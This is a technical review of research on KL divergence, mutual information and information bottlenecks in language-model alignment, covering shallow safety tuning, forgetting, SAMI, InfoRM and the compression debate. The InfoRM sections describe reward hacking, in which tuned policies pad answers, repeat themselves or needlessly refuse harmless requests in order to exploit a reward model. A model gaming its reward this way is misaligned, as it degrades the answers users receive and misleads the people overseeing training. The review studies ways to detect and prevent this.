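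*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. For each pair, it measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position in the same responses to harmful requests. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The tuned Llama model began 96.1% of its own responses to such requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

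Qi and colleagues suggest that training has little effect at later token positions because a policy that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces any other kind of response for the reward model to score. The tuned models would seldom write the responses used in this measurement, so the divergences don't sum to the KL penalty in RLHF, which averages over the policy's own responses.

Even a change confined to the opening of a response can have large effects. Suppose a reference model refuses half of all requests of some kind and answers the other half, and the first token determines which. Tuning raises the share of refusals to 99% and leaves everything after the first token as it was. The entire divergence of 0.64 nats is then at the first position, although almost half the responses now have entirely different content.

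Other kinds of training distribute divergence differently across a response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined two models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on competition mathematics. Average divergence was highest near the beginning, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where models format their answers and stop. Individual responses varied widely, with large changes scattered throughout. *SAVeR²* (2026) used verifiable rewards to train reasoning models for safety, aiming to change more than the opening. Divergence stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. Safety training therefore does not always concentrate its changes in the first few tokens.

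### Does divergence predict forgetting?

Training a model for one purpose can damage its other abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that KL divergence predicts how much a model forgets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewarded success and had no KL penalty. Across dozens of runs with different settings, they measured the drop in accuracy on unrelated benchmarks and the divergence KL(π₀ || π) between the original model π₀ and the trained model π on prompts from the new task. The RLHF penalty uses the reverse order, KL(π || π₀).

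Reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised fine-tuning at the same accuracy on the new task. A quadratic function of the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting across models trained with either method. The researchers attribute the rest to measurement noise.

They also built a smaller test that they could repeat hundreds of times. They trained a small network to recognize items of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many different policies were equally accurate. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the divergence taken in the reverse order explained 93%. Measures of the change in weights or activations explained at most 58%.

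In the same small test, the researchers calculated which correct labels would move the network least in KL divergence and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so the advantage of reinforcement learning does not depend on the algorithm itself.

Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model because it reweights responses that the model already gives. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 50% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer 40% of the time. Removing the wrong answer while keeping the ratio of A to B gives a KL(π || π₀) of 0.51 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on only answer B gives 2.30 nats, with the same perfect accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, policy gradient methods find the successful policy closest to the original model.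 But the proof measures closeness by KL(π || π₀), while their best predictor of forgetting is KL(π₀ || π).

Only one of the comparisons included a preference tuning loss. It used SimPO on the science questions, with correct and incorrect responses from outside sources as the pairs. Like supervised fine-tuning, SimPO produced a larger divergence and more forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that training on the model's own responses matters more than learning from bad examples.

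Later tests have weakened the evidence for a link between divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on general knowledge, supervised fine-tuning gained 11.1 percentage points but lost 38.5 on other tasks, while reinforcement learning gained 14.6 and lost nothing. However, the relation between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold, and removing the KL penalty made little difference except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

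Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found a case where reinforcement learning led to more divergence but less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They studied one small model and measured divergence on the old tasks, so they did not exactly repeat the original test. The result still counts against the simple idea that staying closer to the original model means forgetting less.

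Penalizing divergence during training has given mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) describes supervised training on documents containing new facts. After training on synthetic news, a 3-billion-parameter model's mathematics score fell from 37.2% to 23.9% without a KL penalty, but only to 36.2% with one. After training on biomedical documents, the score fell to 29.7% without the penalty and 28.2% with it.

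One likely reason is that these divergences are measured on the new task's prompts, and a model could behave exactly as before on those while changing completely on others. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that depends on the divergence on the old task, so controlling the divergence on new data helps only if the old and new data are similar. The relation between divergence and forgetting could be stronger for preference tuning than for narrow tasks, because preference-tuning prompts often cover many subjects. The SimPO runs cannot settle this, because their pairs came from checking answers and not from human judgments of quality.

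### Equal numbers, different answers

Entropy and KL divergence measure the size of a change, and their values at each position show where it occurs, but neither shows what changed. Suppose a reference model chooses evenly among four one-token answers, only one of which is correct. One tuned policy gives the correct answer 85% of the time and each of the others 5%. Another gives a particular wrong answer 85% of the time and each of the others 5%. Both policies have an entropy of 0.59 nats and a divergence of 0.80 nats from the reference model, so we have to read the answers to tell the policies apart.

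An average can also hide where in a response the choices occur. Yang and colleagues give the example of two models that write two-token responses. One chooses evenly between two tokens at each step. The other chooses evenly among four tokens at the first step, and that choice determines the second token. Both have an average branching factor of 2, but only the first model still has a choice at the second step.

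Variety of wording is also different from variety of meaning. A policy that says "yes" in eight equally likely ways has an entropy of 2.08 nats, while one that says either "yes" or "no" in a fixed wording has at most 0.69 nats, even though its answers can contradict each other. To measure variety of meaning, researchers can group responses that say the same thing and compute the entropy over the groups, which is called semantic entropy.

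Yang and colleagues connect the lower branching factor to earlier findings that tuned models give less varied responses, including those of Kirk and colleagues on RLHF. Whether this loss of diversity is harmful depends on the task. A drop in branching factor from 4 to 2 is good if the tuned model has stopped making arithmetic mistakes, but not if it now gives every story the same plot.

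## What happens when an information term is deliberately put into training?

Some researchers add an information term to the training objective. In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information: Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) train a model to make its responses depend more on written principles. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) restrict the information that a reward model can keep about each response. Both teams report gains over their baselines, but it is less clear how much of those gains comes from the information terms.

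### How SAMI ties responses to principles

SAMI, a method from Fränken and colleagues, uses no preference labels or example responses, so it is an alternative to preference tuning rather than a form of it. It assumes that a base model already weakly associates a principle such as "be concise" with concise text, and that training can strengthen this association. The training target is I(G; Y | X), the mutual information (MI) between the principle G and the response Y given the prompt X. As with MI-EPO, the method for adjustable priorities, training can change the MI itself, not only the estimate of it.

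First, a language model writes principles and their opposites. For dialogue, combining helpful or unhelpful with harmless or harmful gave four sets of instructions, which the researchers call constitutions. For each prompt, the method picks two constitutions and has the policy write one response under each. It then computes the log-probability of both responses under both constitutions. With single principles in place of constitutions, the matrix might look like this:

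| | Response written under "be concise" | Response written under "be thorough" |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability given "be concise" | −20 | −31 |
| Log-probability given "be thorough" | −22 | −30 |

A softmax down each column converts the log-probabilities into the probability that each principle produced the response. The correct principle gets 88% in the first column and 73% in the second, for an average loss of 0.22 nats, so the InfoNCE bound is log 2 − 0.22, or 0.47 nats. A softmax across each row gives the probability that each response belongs to the principle. The correct response gets a probability near 1 in the top row but near 0 in the bottom row, where the short response is about 3,000 times as probable as the long one. SAMI minimizes the average of the column and row losses, which raises the diagonal entries relative to the others.

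Short responses tend to be more probable than long ones under any principle, so the row comparison depends heavily on length. Dividing each probability by the response's overall probability would correct this. Fränken and colleagues skip that step by assuming that all sampled responses are equally probable overall. This doesn't invalidate the bound, because InfoNCE allows any critic, but it can make the bound very loose. The policy also generates its responses by always choosing the most likely token, so they aren't the random samples that the bound requires.

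Training has three rounds. Each round starts again from the base model but uses responses from the previous round's model. Even the last round makes only six to twelve updates, depending on the model, with 128 prompts per update. The researchers keep training short because longer training can make the model forget what it had learned and produce "gibberish". They report that a KL penalty did not help in early tests. The objective does not prevent gibberish, because a policy that outputs one meaningless string under one principle and a different string under its opposite has the highest possible MI.

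### Following a principle or doing the opposite

Suppose one policy gives short answers when told to be concise and long answers when told to be thorough, and another policy does the reverse. Under either policy, you can tell which principle was given from the length of the answer, so both have 1 bit of mutual information between principle and answer.

This holds for any set of equally likely principles, because swapping their labels leaves MI unchanged. SAMI's loss doesn't change either, because it counts a response as a match for whichever principle was in the prompt when the policy generated it. The objective therefore rewards responses that depend on the principle, whether or not they follow it.

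The direction has to come from the base model. Suppose the base model gives the requested kind of answer with probability p, under either of the two principles. The MI is then

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p.

The mutual information (MI) is 0.029 bits at both p = 0.6 and p = 0.4. Its slope is proportional to log(p / (1 − p)), which is positive above one half and negative below it. Maximizing MI therefore amplifies even a slight tendency to obey or to do the opposite. At exactly one half the slope is zero, so it pushes the model in neither direction.

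Fränken and colleagues say that SAMI needs at least a weak initial connection between principles and appropriate behavior. Their prompts help supply one by telling the model to follow the constitution's principles. Before training, they also remove dialogue responses that begin with "I'm sorry" to avoid overfitting to evasive answers. This filtering reflects a human judgment about good behavior that is not part of the MI objective. In MI-EPO, reward models provided guidance about good behavior throughout training.

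A response can also reveal its principle by naming it. Under one dialogue constitution, responses should be "detailed and insightful", and the trained model introduced a pumpkin pie recipe with those words. Other responses refer to "my constitution" or contain the phrase "As per the constitution". A policy that quoted its principle and then answered as before would reach the maximum MI without following the principle.

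The objective also doesn't depend on whether the principles are good or bad. Two of the four dialogue constitutions contain instructions to disregard ethics and the law, and SAMI strengthens their influence on the responses too. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that the method could help train models that follow harmful principles, and they kept their dialogue responses out of the public code repository to prevent misuse.

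### How well did SAMI work?

In the 2024 dialogue experiment, Fränken and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and had GPT-4 judge which of two responses better fit the helpful and harmless constitution. The trained model beat the base model in 66% of comparisons on ordinary requests and 77% on potentially harmful ones. Against Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model with standard instruction tuning, it won 54% and 57% of comparisons, respectively. Each figure comes from 250 prompts and has a standard error of about 3 points, so 54% is hard to distinguish from a tie.

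These win rates include a correction for length, because responses grew longer during training and GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. The researchers computed one win rate for responses longer than the base model's and another for the rest, then averaged the two.

The bound on the MI started at 1.27 for ordinary requests and 1.91 for potentially harmful ones, and it rose during training. The paper gives no unit, but with four constitutions a bound of this kind cannot exceed log 4, which is 1.39 nats or 2 bits, so 1.91 makes sense only in bits. If so, the base model was already close to the maximum on potentially harmful requests, where the bound could rise by at most 0.09 bits, compared with 0.73 bits on ordinary requests. The win rate nevertheless reached 77% on potentially harmful requests and only 66% on ordinary ones, so a larger increase in MI evidently did not produce the higher win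 rate.

For summaries of Reddit posts, the bounds started much lower, at 0.10 for Mistral-7B and 0.19 for the larger Mixtral-8x7B when Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the principles. After training with those principles, Mistral-7B beat its base model in 71% of comparisons and Mixtral beat its own in 63%. The win rates were almost the same, 70% and 62%, when the much stronger Claude Opus wrote the principles. Only the trained Mixtral also beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, in 65% to 68% of comparisons.

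The most persuasive experiment tested the model on principles it had not seen in training. Fränken and colleagues trained Llama3-70B on principles for fifteen summary styles, including pirate speech and emojis, and tested it on five others, including satire and sarcasm. It beat the base model in 60% of comparisons on the trained styles and 63% on the new ones. When it reasoned about the principles before writing, it won 68% and 67%. This suggests that the model learned to follow principles more closely in general. The comparisons don't show how much the contrast between principles contributed, because ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own responses might also have helped.

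A later method, *ENIGMA* (2025), adds an InfoNCE term for principles to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. It applies the critic to averaged representations of the principle and the response, not to response probabilities. The InfoNCE bound could therefore rise because the representations changed, even if the responses depended on the principle no more than before. The paper notes that the bound cannot exceed log N, where N is the number of candidates. A direct adaptation of SAMI made each training step take about ten times as long as with GRPO alone, while contrasting examples already in the same batch kept the time to between 1.0 and 1.2 times that of GRPO. *ENIGMA* leaves the effect of this change on performance to future work.

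### A bottleneck inside the reward model

Unlike SAMI, which raises an MI, InfoRM is designed to lower one. It is meant to prevent reward hacking, also called reward overoptimization, in which a policy earns higher scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model while its answers get worse. For example, annotators often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be long. A reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy then learns to pad its answers. Reward hacking can also produce endless repetition or refusals of harmless requests.

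Miao and colleagues place a narrow, noisy channel between the text and its score. An encoder built from a language model reads the prompt and response, and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each of up to 128 latent variables. The reward model draws a value for each variable from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and a small network g turns the values into a score. With X for the text, T for the latent variables and C for the annotator's verdict, the objective is

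maximize I(T; C) − κ · I(X; T | C).

The first term is the information that the latent variables carry about the verdict. The second is whatever else they record about the text, and κ sets its price. (The paper writes κ as β.)

Neither term can be computed directly, so Miao and colleagues use bounds. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss takes the place of the first term, as in any reward model. For the second term, note that the latent variables depend on the verdict only through the text, so

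I(X; T) = I(T; C) + I(X; T | C).

I(X; T) is therefore an upper limit on the second term, and exceeds it by at most log 2, the largest possible entropy of a two-way verdict. I(X; T) is itself at most the average KL divergence of the latent distribution from a standard normal. This follows from the identity that relates a KL penalty to MI, which applies here because the standard normal is the same for every text. The loss for a preference pair is then

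−log σ(g(t_w) − g(t_l)) + κ · (KL_w + KL_l),

where t_w and t_l are the latent values drawn for the chosen and rejected responses. Each latent variable contributes ½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²) to the KL terms.

### Does InfoRM reduce reward hacking?

To observe reward hacking directly, Miao and colleagues simulated the annotators with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, reversing 25% of the labels in one version of the data, and then tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO. With a standard reward model, the learned score kept rising in later training while the gold score fell. With InfoRM, both scores rose throughout. A small KL penalty also reduced hacking with the standard reward model, but coefficients above 0.001 lowered the final gold score.

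The team then tuned Vicuna-7B on real preference data and had GPT-4 compare the answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost, and the rest were ties. Helpful and Harmless are test sets from the same collection as the training data, AlpacaFarm contains unfamiliar instructions, and TL;DR is a separate summarization task. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, and WARM averages their weights.

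| Opponent | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 54.5 to 12.0 | 54.2 to 13.3 | 45.1 to 23.5 | 70.4 to 11.6 |
| Standard, with KL penalty | 49.0 to 19.5 | 44.3 to 11.4 | 38.5 to 26.3 | 68.6 to 9.8 |
| Ensemble | 43.1 to 23.8 | 49.3 to 15.9 | 37.3 to 24.9 | 61.4 to 10.5 |
| WARM | 41.1 to 25.5 | 49.3 to 12.2 | 30.3 to 29.2 | 63.1 to 18.3 |

InfoRM won more often than it lost in every comparison, although WARM nearly matched it on AlpacaFarm. Adding its information bottleneck to an ensemble or to WARM improved both, so the bottleneck does more than duplicate their effect.

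Accuracy tests the reward models directly, without involving a policy. On the helpful and harmless test pairs, InfoRM and the standard reward model both scored about 73%. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, InfoRM scored 46.9% and the standard model 40.6%. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which extends this work, repeated the comparison with four language models and four unfamiliar benchmarks. InfoRM scored higher in all sixteen cases, by 0.4 to 6.2 points. The bottleneck therefore changes something that accuracy on familiar pairs, the usual measure of a reward model, does not detect.

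### Outliers as a warning sign

InfoRM's latent variables also helped detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues plotted the latent values of responses from before and after reinforcement learning, and had GPT-4 mark responses as hacked if they were repetitive, overcautious or off topic. Most hacked responses lay far from the original model's responses in the plot. In a standard reward model, outliers were a much less reliable sign of hacking.

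The 2024 paper measured this drift by grouping the tuned policy's responses into clusters. It multiplied the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest response of the original model by the cluster's size, then added up the results to get an index. With a standard reward model, the index jumped after 600 to 700 training steps, when the outliers appeared. Miao and colleagues suggest stopping training when a change in the index is more than ten times the average of its earlier changes.

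The 2025 extension uses the Mahalanobis distance instead:

D(t) = √((t − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (t − m)),

where m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the original model's responses in the latent space. This distance takes into account how much responses normally vary in each direction. If the standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 5 is unremarkable in the first but extreme in the second. In tests with Llama2-7B, the Mahalanobis distance separated hacked responses clearly from normal ones, while ordinary Euclidean distance left a heavy overlap.

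If the original model's latent values are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, and a response with a p-value below 0.01 counts as an outlier. With 128 latent variables, the cutoff distance is about 13, compared with a typical 11. Miao and colleagues use the share of outliers as an index of hacking. However, they first transform the latent values to make hacked responses stand out and discard extreme responses of the original model, so the false alarm rate may not be exactly 1%.

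A large distance shows only that a response is unusual for the original model. A policy that learned a better but unfamiliar way of answering could also produce a large distance. Flattery might not produce one if the original model often flattered users too.

### From detection to a penalty

The 2025 extension also puts the distance into training, in an objective called IBL:

maximize, over policies: the average of r(x, y) − γ · D(t).

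Here t is the latent representation of the response, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. An ordinary KL penalty applies to any change in token probabilities, including harmless rewording. IBL penalizes only changes that alter the latent representation, which leaves the policy more freedom. But if the encoder discards information about factual accuracy, a policy can become less accurate without affecting its score or its penalty, whereas a KL penalty would still register the change.

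Miao and colleagues also derive the penalty from caution about an uncertain reward. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of latent values, θ · t, and that the preference data determine the weights θ only up to some error. If the true weights can lie anywhere in the ellipsoid (θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ B around the estimate θ̂, the lowest score a response could deserve is

θ̂ · t − √B · √(tᵀ Σ⁻¹ t).

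The second term is the Mahalanobis distance from zero, and measuring it from the mean m instead gives IBL. This is a sensible reason to distrust high scores for unusual responses, but the actual scoring network isn't linear. The argument also doesn't use MI, and it would apply to any reward model with a linear last layer.

The extension compared these methods on four models. The table shows win and loss percentages against a standard reward model with a KL penalty.

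| Model | InfoRM, Helpful | InfoRM, Harmless | InfoRM with IBL, Helpful | InfoRM with IBL, Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 to 9.9 | 34.9 to 28.4 | 66.3 to 9.6 | 42.8 to 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 to 9.1 | 37.6 to 32.9 | 76.1 to 8.8 | 45.2 to 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 to 14.7 | 29.7 to 37.8 | 64.8 to 11.3 | 33.9 to 27.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 to 12.1 | 25.1 to 27.3 | 71.2 to 6.9 | 42.1 to 18.8 |

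On harmlessness data, the bottleneck alone doesn't reliably beat a KL penalty, and with Qwen2.5 and Llama3 it loses more often than it wins. Miao and colleagues found that some reward hacking remained on these prompts, and IBL reduced it.

A fairer test of IBL keeps the reward model fixed and changes only the penalty. With InfoRM as the reward model, IBL clearly beat a KL penalty on helpfulness data, for example by 57.0% to 13.0% with Llama2. On harmlessness data, its lead was only 4 to 6 points. IBL also helped less when hacking was rare. In a run with twice as many helpful prompts as harmless ones, InfoRM with IBL beat InfoRM alone on helpfulness data by 26.3% to 24.0%.

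### Removing irrelevant information, or ordinary regularization?

Miao and colleagues attribute InfoRM's success to the bottleneck removing information irrelevant to human preferences. But the loss favors any feature that predicts the verdicts in the training data, as length often does, whether or not people care about that feature.

Suppose each pair contains one long and one short response, and length is the only feature available. If the longer response wins with probability p, encoding length lowers the preference loss by at most (2p − 1)² nats for each nat of KL divergence it adds. The bottleneck therefore keeps length only if (2p − 1)² is greater than κ. At κ = 0.1, the setting that worked best, the threshold is p = 66%. The bottleneck would then keep a misleading preference for length that predicts 70% of the verdicts but drop a real virtue that predicts only 60%.

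Real encoders have many features and can merge them into a single score before adding noise. This can preserve weak but useful features, as well as length. The bottleneck encourages the encoder to drop length if the latent variables already record the quality that makes long answers better, such as their detail. But the encoder could equally keep length and drop detail if length is easier to extract.

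If every standard deviation s stays at 1, the KL term for each latent variable is μ²/2, so InfoRM adds random noise to its activations and penalizes their squared size, two common ways to keep a network from overfitting. This could explain why InfoRM handles reversed labels well, since a network that cannot store much detail about its examples has trouble memorizing the mislabeled ones.

Both papers report that policies tuned with InfoRM write much shorter responses and refuse harmless requests less often than policies tuned with a standard reward model. The papers present these results as evidence that the bottleneck filters out irrelevant information. Both changes are improvements, but any method that stops a policy from exploiting its reward model should reduce padding and needless refusals. A more direct test would measure how well the latent variables predict response length once the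 verdict is known.

The experiments that vary κ come closest to an ablation. With Llama2 on helpfulness data, outliers rose sharply late in training when κ was below 0.1, and hacking disappeared at 0.1 and above. In the 2024 tests, 128 latent variables worked best. The bottleneck clearly matters, but a higher κ both removes more information and regularizes more strongly, so either effect could explain the result.

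InfoRM differs from a standard reward model in more than the information term. A standard model computes its score with one linear layer, while InfoRM compresses the text into a short vector and adds a nonlinear scoring network. To isolate the effect of the information term, we would need to compare InfoRM with a reward model that has the same layers and noise but no KL term, and with another that uses an ordinary penalty on activation size. Comparisons with ensembles and WARM do not isolate this effect.

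Both papers also cite a theorem that bounds the error on new data by a quantity containing √(log I(X; T)). When I(X; T) is below 1 nat, the logarithm is negative and the bound is undefined, although the bound should be most useful when compression is strong. The theorem's other version depends on the number of possible latent values, which is infinite for a normal distribution. Researchers also disagree about whether compression helps ordinary networks generalize.

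## What did the information bottleneck debate establish?

The idea that compression helps a network generalize goes back to a 2015 proposal by Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky. They treated a network's layers as a chain of summaries of its input. For each layer, they suggested plotting I(X; T), the mutual information (MI) between the input X and the layer's representation T, and I(T; Y), the MI between T and the label Y that the network should predict. They argued that good layers should approach the information bottleneck's optimal tradeoff, keeping as little information as possible about the input for the amount they provide about the label.

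### Two phases of training

Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that ordinary training seemed to produce such layers without explicitly optimizing for them. Their task was small enough to enumerate, with 4,096 equally likely 12-bit inputs and a yes-or-no label. The networks narrowed from 12 neurons to 2 and used tanh, an S-shaped activation function whose output stays between −1 and 1. To compute MI, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins, replaced each neuron's output with its bin number, and counted how often each combination occurred.

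Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that training had two phases in all 50 random initializations. For a few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of passes after that, their measured information about the input fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this second phase, compression, was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning. But when they trained on only 5% of the inputs, compression also removed information about the label.

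They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each update from a small batch of examples. After about 350 passes through the training data, the average gradient became smaller than its fluctuations between batches. From then on, they argued, the weights change randomly among settings that fit the data, and this drives the layers to keep little information about the input.

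Under the same account, using many layers shortens the random wandering. If the time it takes grows exponentially with the amount of compression, removing 10 nats in one step takes time proportional to e^10, or about 22,000. Splitting the compression across five layers that remove 2 nats each reduces this to 5 · e², or about 37. In the experiments, networks with one hidden layer had too little information about the label even after 10,000 passes, while networks with six had all of it within 400.

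### A different activation function

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) reproduced the two phases with the original code, then changed only the activation function, from tanh to ReLU. ReLU is more widely used, and it turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU, the measured information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, with no compression phase.

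A model with a single hidden neuron shows why tanh is different. The neuron multiplies a normally distributed input with standard deviation 1 by a weight w and applies tanh, and the outputs are sorted into 30 bins. At w = 1, the outputs spread over all the bins and the measured MI is about 4.9 bits. At w = 10, 87% of the outputs land in the two end bins, and the MI is only 2.0 bits. As w grows further, the MI approaches 1 bit, because the bins then reveal little more than the sign of the input. Training usually makes weights larger, so a tanh network can appear to compress simply because its neurons saturate. With ReLU, positive outputs keep spreading out as w grows, so the measured MI keeps rising.

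The link between compression and generalization also did not hold. Saxe and colleagues found tanh networks that compressed but still overfitted when trained on 30% of the data. They also trained networks without activation functions, for which they could calculate the MI exactly by assuming a fixed amount of measurement noise. None of these networks compressed, but some generalized well and others badly, depending on the amount of training data.

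Compression didn't require random updates either. When the researchers computed each update from the full dataset, which removes the randomness, tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The researchers also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random fluctuations in the updates make the weights differ between training runs, but this doesn't imply that the network from any single run discards information about its inputs.

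An experiment by Saxe and colleagues supported part of the original intuition, that networks discard irrelevant information. They gave a network 30 useful inputs and 70 that were pure noise. Information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell, but total information about the input did not follow this pattern. The network discarded the noise while it learned the task, so there was no separate compression phase.

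According to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during peer review that their critics did not know how to estimate MI, and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression. In 2019, Noshad and colleagues introduced another estimator and found compression in a ReLU network. Of the earlier studies that Lorenzen and colleagues list, six observed compression, six did not and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv and Alex Alemi wrote one of the six that did not, on infinitely wide networks. Shwartz-Ziv's dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), includes both that study and the original one.

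### Why the true value could not change

Both sides were estimating a quantity whose true value we can work out without an experiment. A network with no built-in noise computes T from X by a fixed rule, so knowing X leaves no uncertainty about T. Therefore

I(X; T) = H(T) − H(T | X) = H(T).

If no two inputs X share a representation T, X and T determine each other. T is then exactly as uncertain as X, so I(X; T) = H(X), which is 12 bits for 4,096 equally likely inputs. The mutual information with the label Y is also fixed, at I(T; Y) = I(X; Y).

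*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that this condition holds for tanh networks at all but a negligible set of weights. Even a narrow layer can keep inputs distinct, because real numbers can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. The true MI therefore stays at 12 bits in every hidden layer throughout training. (For continuous inputs it is infinite.) When the researchers made the bins smaller, the measured curves flattened and approached 12 bits.

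The fall in measured MI therefore came from the binning. A layer of two neurons with 30 bins each has 900 possible states, so its binned MI can't exceed about 9.8 bits, whatever the network has learned. ReLU networks are a partial exception because ReLU maps all negative values to zero, which can make different inputs permanently indistinguishable.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had seen part of the problem. *Opening the Black Box* explains that the MI of a deterministic rule doesn't depend on the rule's complexity, and recommends adding a little noise so that it does. Binning has a similar effect. But as Saxe and colleagues objected, the networks contained neither noise nor bins, so the experimenter chose how much of either to add.

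### Compression as clustering

To make the MI meaningful, Goldfeld and colleagues made noise part of the network by adding a small random value to the output of every hidden neuron, both in training and in use. This hardly affected performance. A digit classifier made 50 errors on average without noise, 50 with a noise standard deviation of 0.05 and 86 with 0.2. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the noisy and noiseless networks also learned closely related representations when the noise was small.

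With noise added, I(X; T) is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that remain distinguishable. Suppose training gathers the 4,096 inputs into 64 equal clusters, each much tighter than the noise and far from the others. I(X; T) is then about 6 bits, even though the inputs still have 4,096 different positions before the noise is added.

In the original tanh network, the noisy MI fell during training when the representations of inputs with the same label moved closer together. The binned measure followed the same trend, so the earlier experiments had detected a real change in how the representations were arranged. Goldfeld and colleagues also built a small network that clustered its inputs and lost MI without any saturating neurons, so saturation is only one way that clustering can arise.

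Clustering did not guarantee good generalization. In the tanh network, test loss began to rise after about 3,200 passes while two layers were still compressing. A penalty that kept the rows of each weight matrix nearly perpendicular and of equal length prevented clustering and compression. With the penalty, test loss no longer rose, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without it. This result comes from one small task, but it shows that a network can generalize well without compression.

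The amount of noise can even determine whether the MI rises or falls. With little noise, inputs from the same class start out distinguishable and merge as the clusters tighten, so the MI falls. If there is a lot of noise, inputs from the same class are indistinguishable from the start, and the only visible change is that the classes move apart, so the MI rises.

### Exact measurement in coarse networks

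Lorenzen and colleagues removed the estimation problem by training networks whose neurons could output only 256 different values. Each layer received these rounded values as its input. Because the number of possible states was finite, the researchers could compute the MI exactly, without binning the outputs afterwards.

In 50 repetitions of the original task with each activation function, the output layers of both tanh and ReLU networks first gained information about the input and then lost some. Among the hidden layers, only the last one in tanh networks showed a compression phase, and none did in ReLU networks. The first report of compression was therefore not purely an artifact of binning, but the critics were right that compression depends on the activation function.

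The same study shows that binning can give misleading estimates. With 30 bins, a later layer of a ReLU network appeared to have more information about the label than an earlier one, which violates the data processing inequality.

The results also depended on network size. For handwritten digits, Lorenzen and colleagues found small compression phases in a ReLU network with a two-neuron layer, which limited its accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but their MI stayed at its maximum in nearly every layer, even when each neuron could take only 256 values. Networks that perform well can therefore have so many possible states that exact MI reveals almost nothing about them.

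Modern architectures make compression even less likely. Alomrani (2021) points out in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* that residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, let information avoid the bottleneck. He also notes that some networks achieve state-of-the-art results even though they are invertible by design and so cannot lose information. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, use residual connections throughout.

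### Do language models lose any information about a text?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the map from token sequences to last-token representations is almost surely injective, meaning that different sequences produce different representations. This holds even though many parts of a transformer can map different inputs to the same output. Normalization, for example, discards the overall scale of a vector. The two facts are compatible because a language model receives sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, not arbitrary vectors.

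The proof treats the squared distance between two different texts' representations as a function of the model's weights. If every component of the model is smooth enough (technically, real-analytic), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of volume zero. The proof rules out the first possibility by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two texts different representations. Random initialization therefore has zero probability of producing a collision, where both texts get the same representation. Gradient descent doesn't change this, because a step cannot map a region of positive volume into the set of weights where collisions occur. There are finitely many texts up to a given length, so the result holds for all of them together.

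The theorem assumes a decoder-only transformer, smooth activation functions such as GELU, initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient descent steps on the usual next-token loss. It would fail if someone gave two tokens identical embeddings by hand. DPO's loss is also smooth, so the same reasoning should extend to it except at a few isolated step sizes. PPO would need a separate argument because clipping makes its loss not smooth everywhere.

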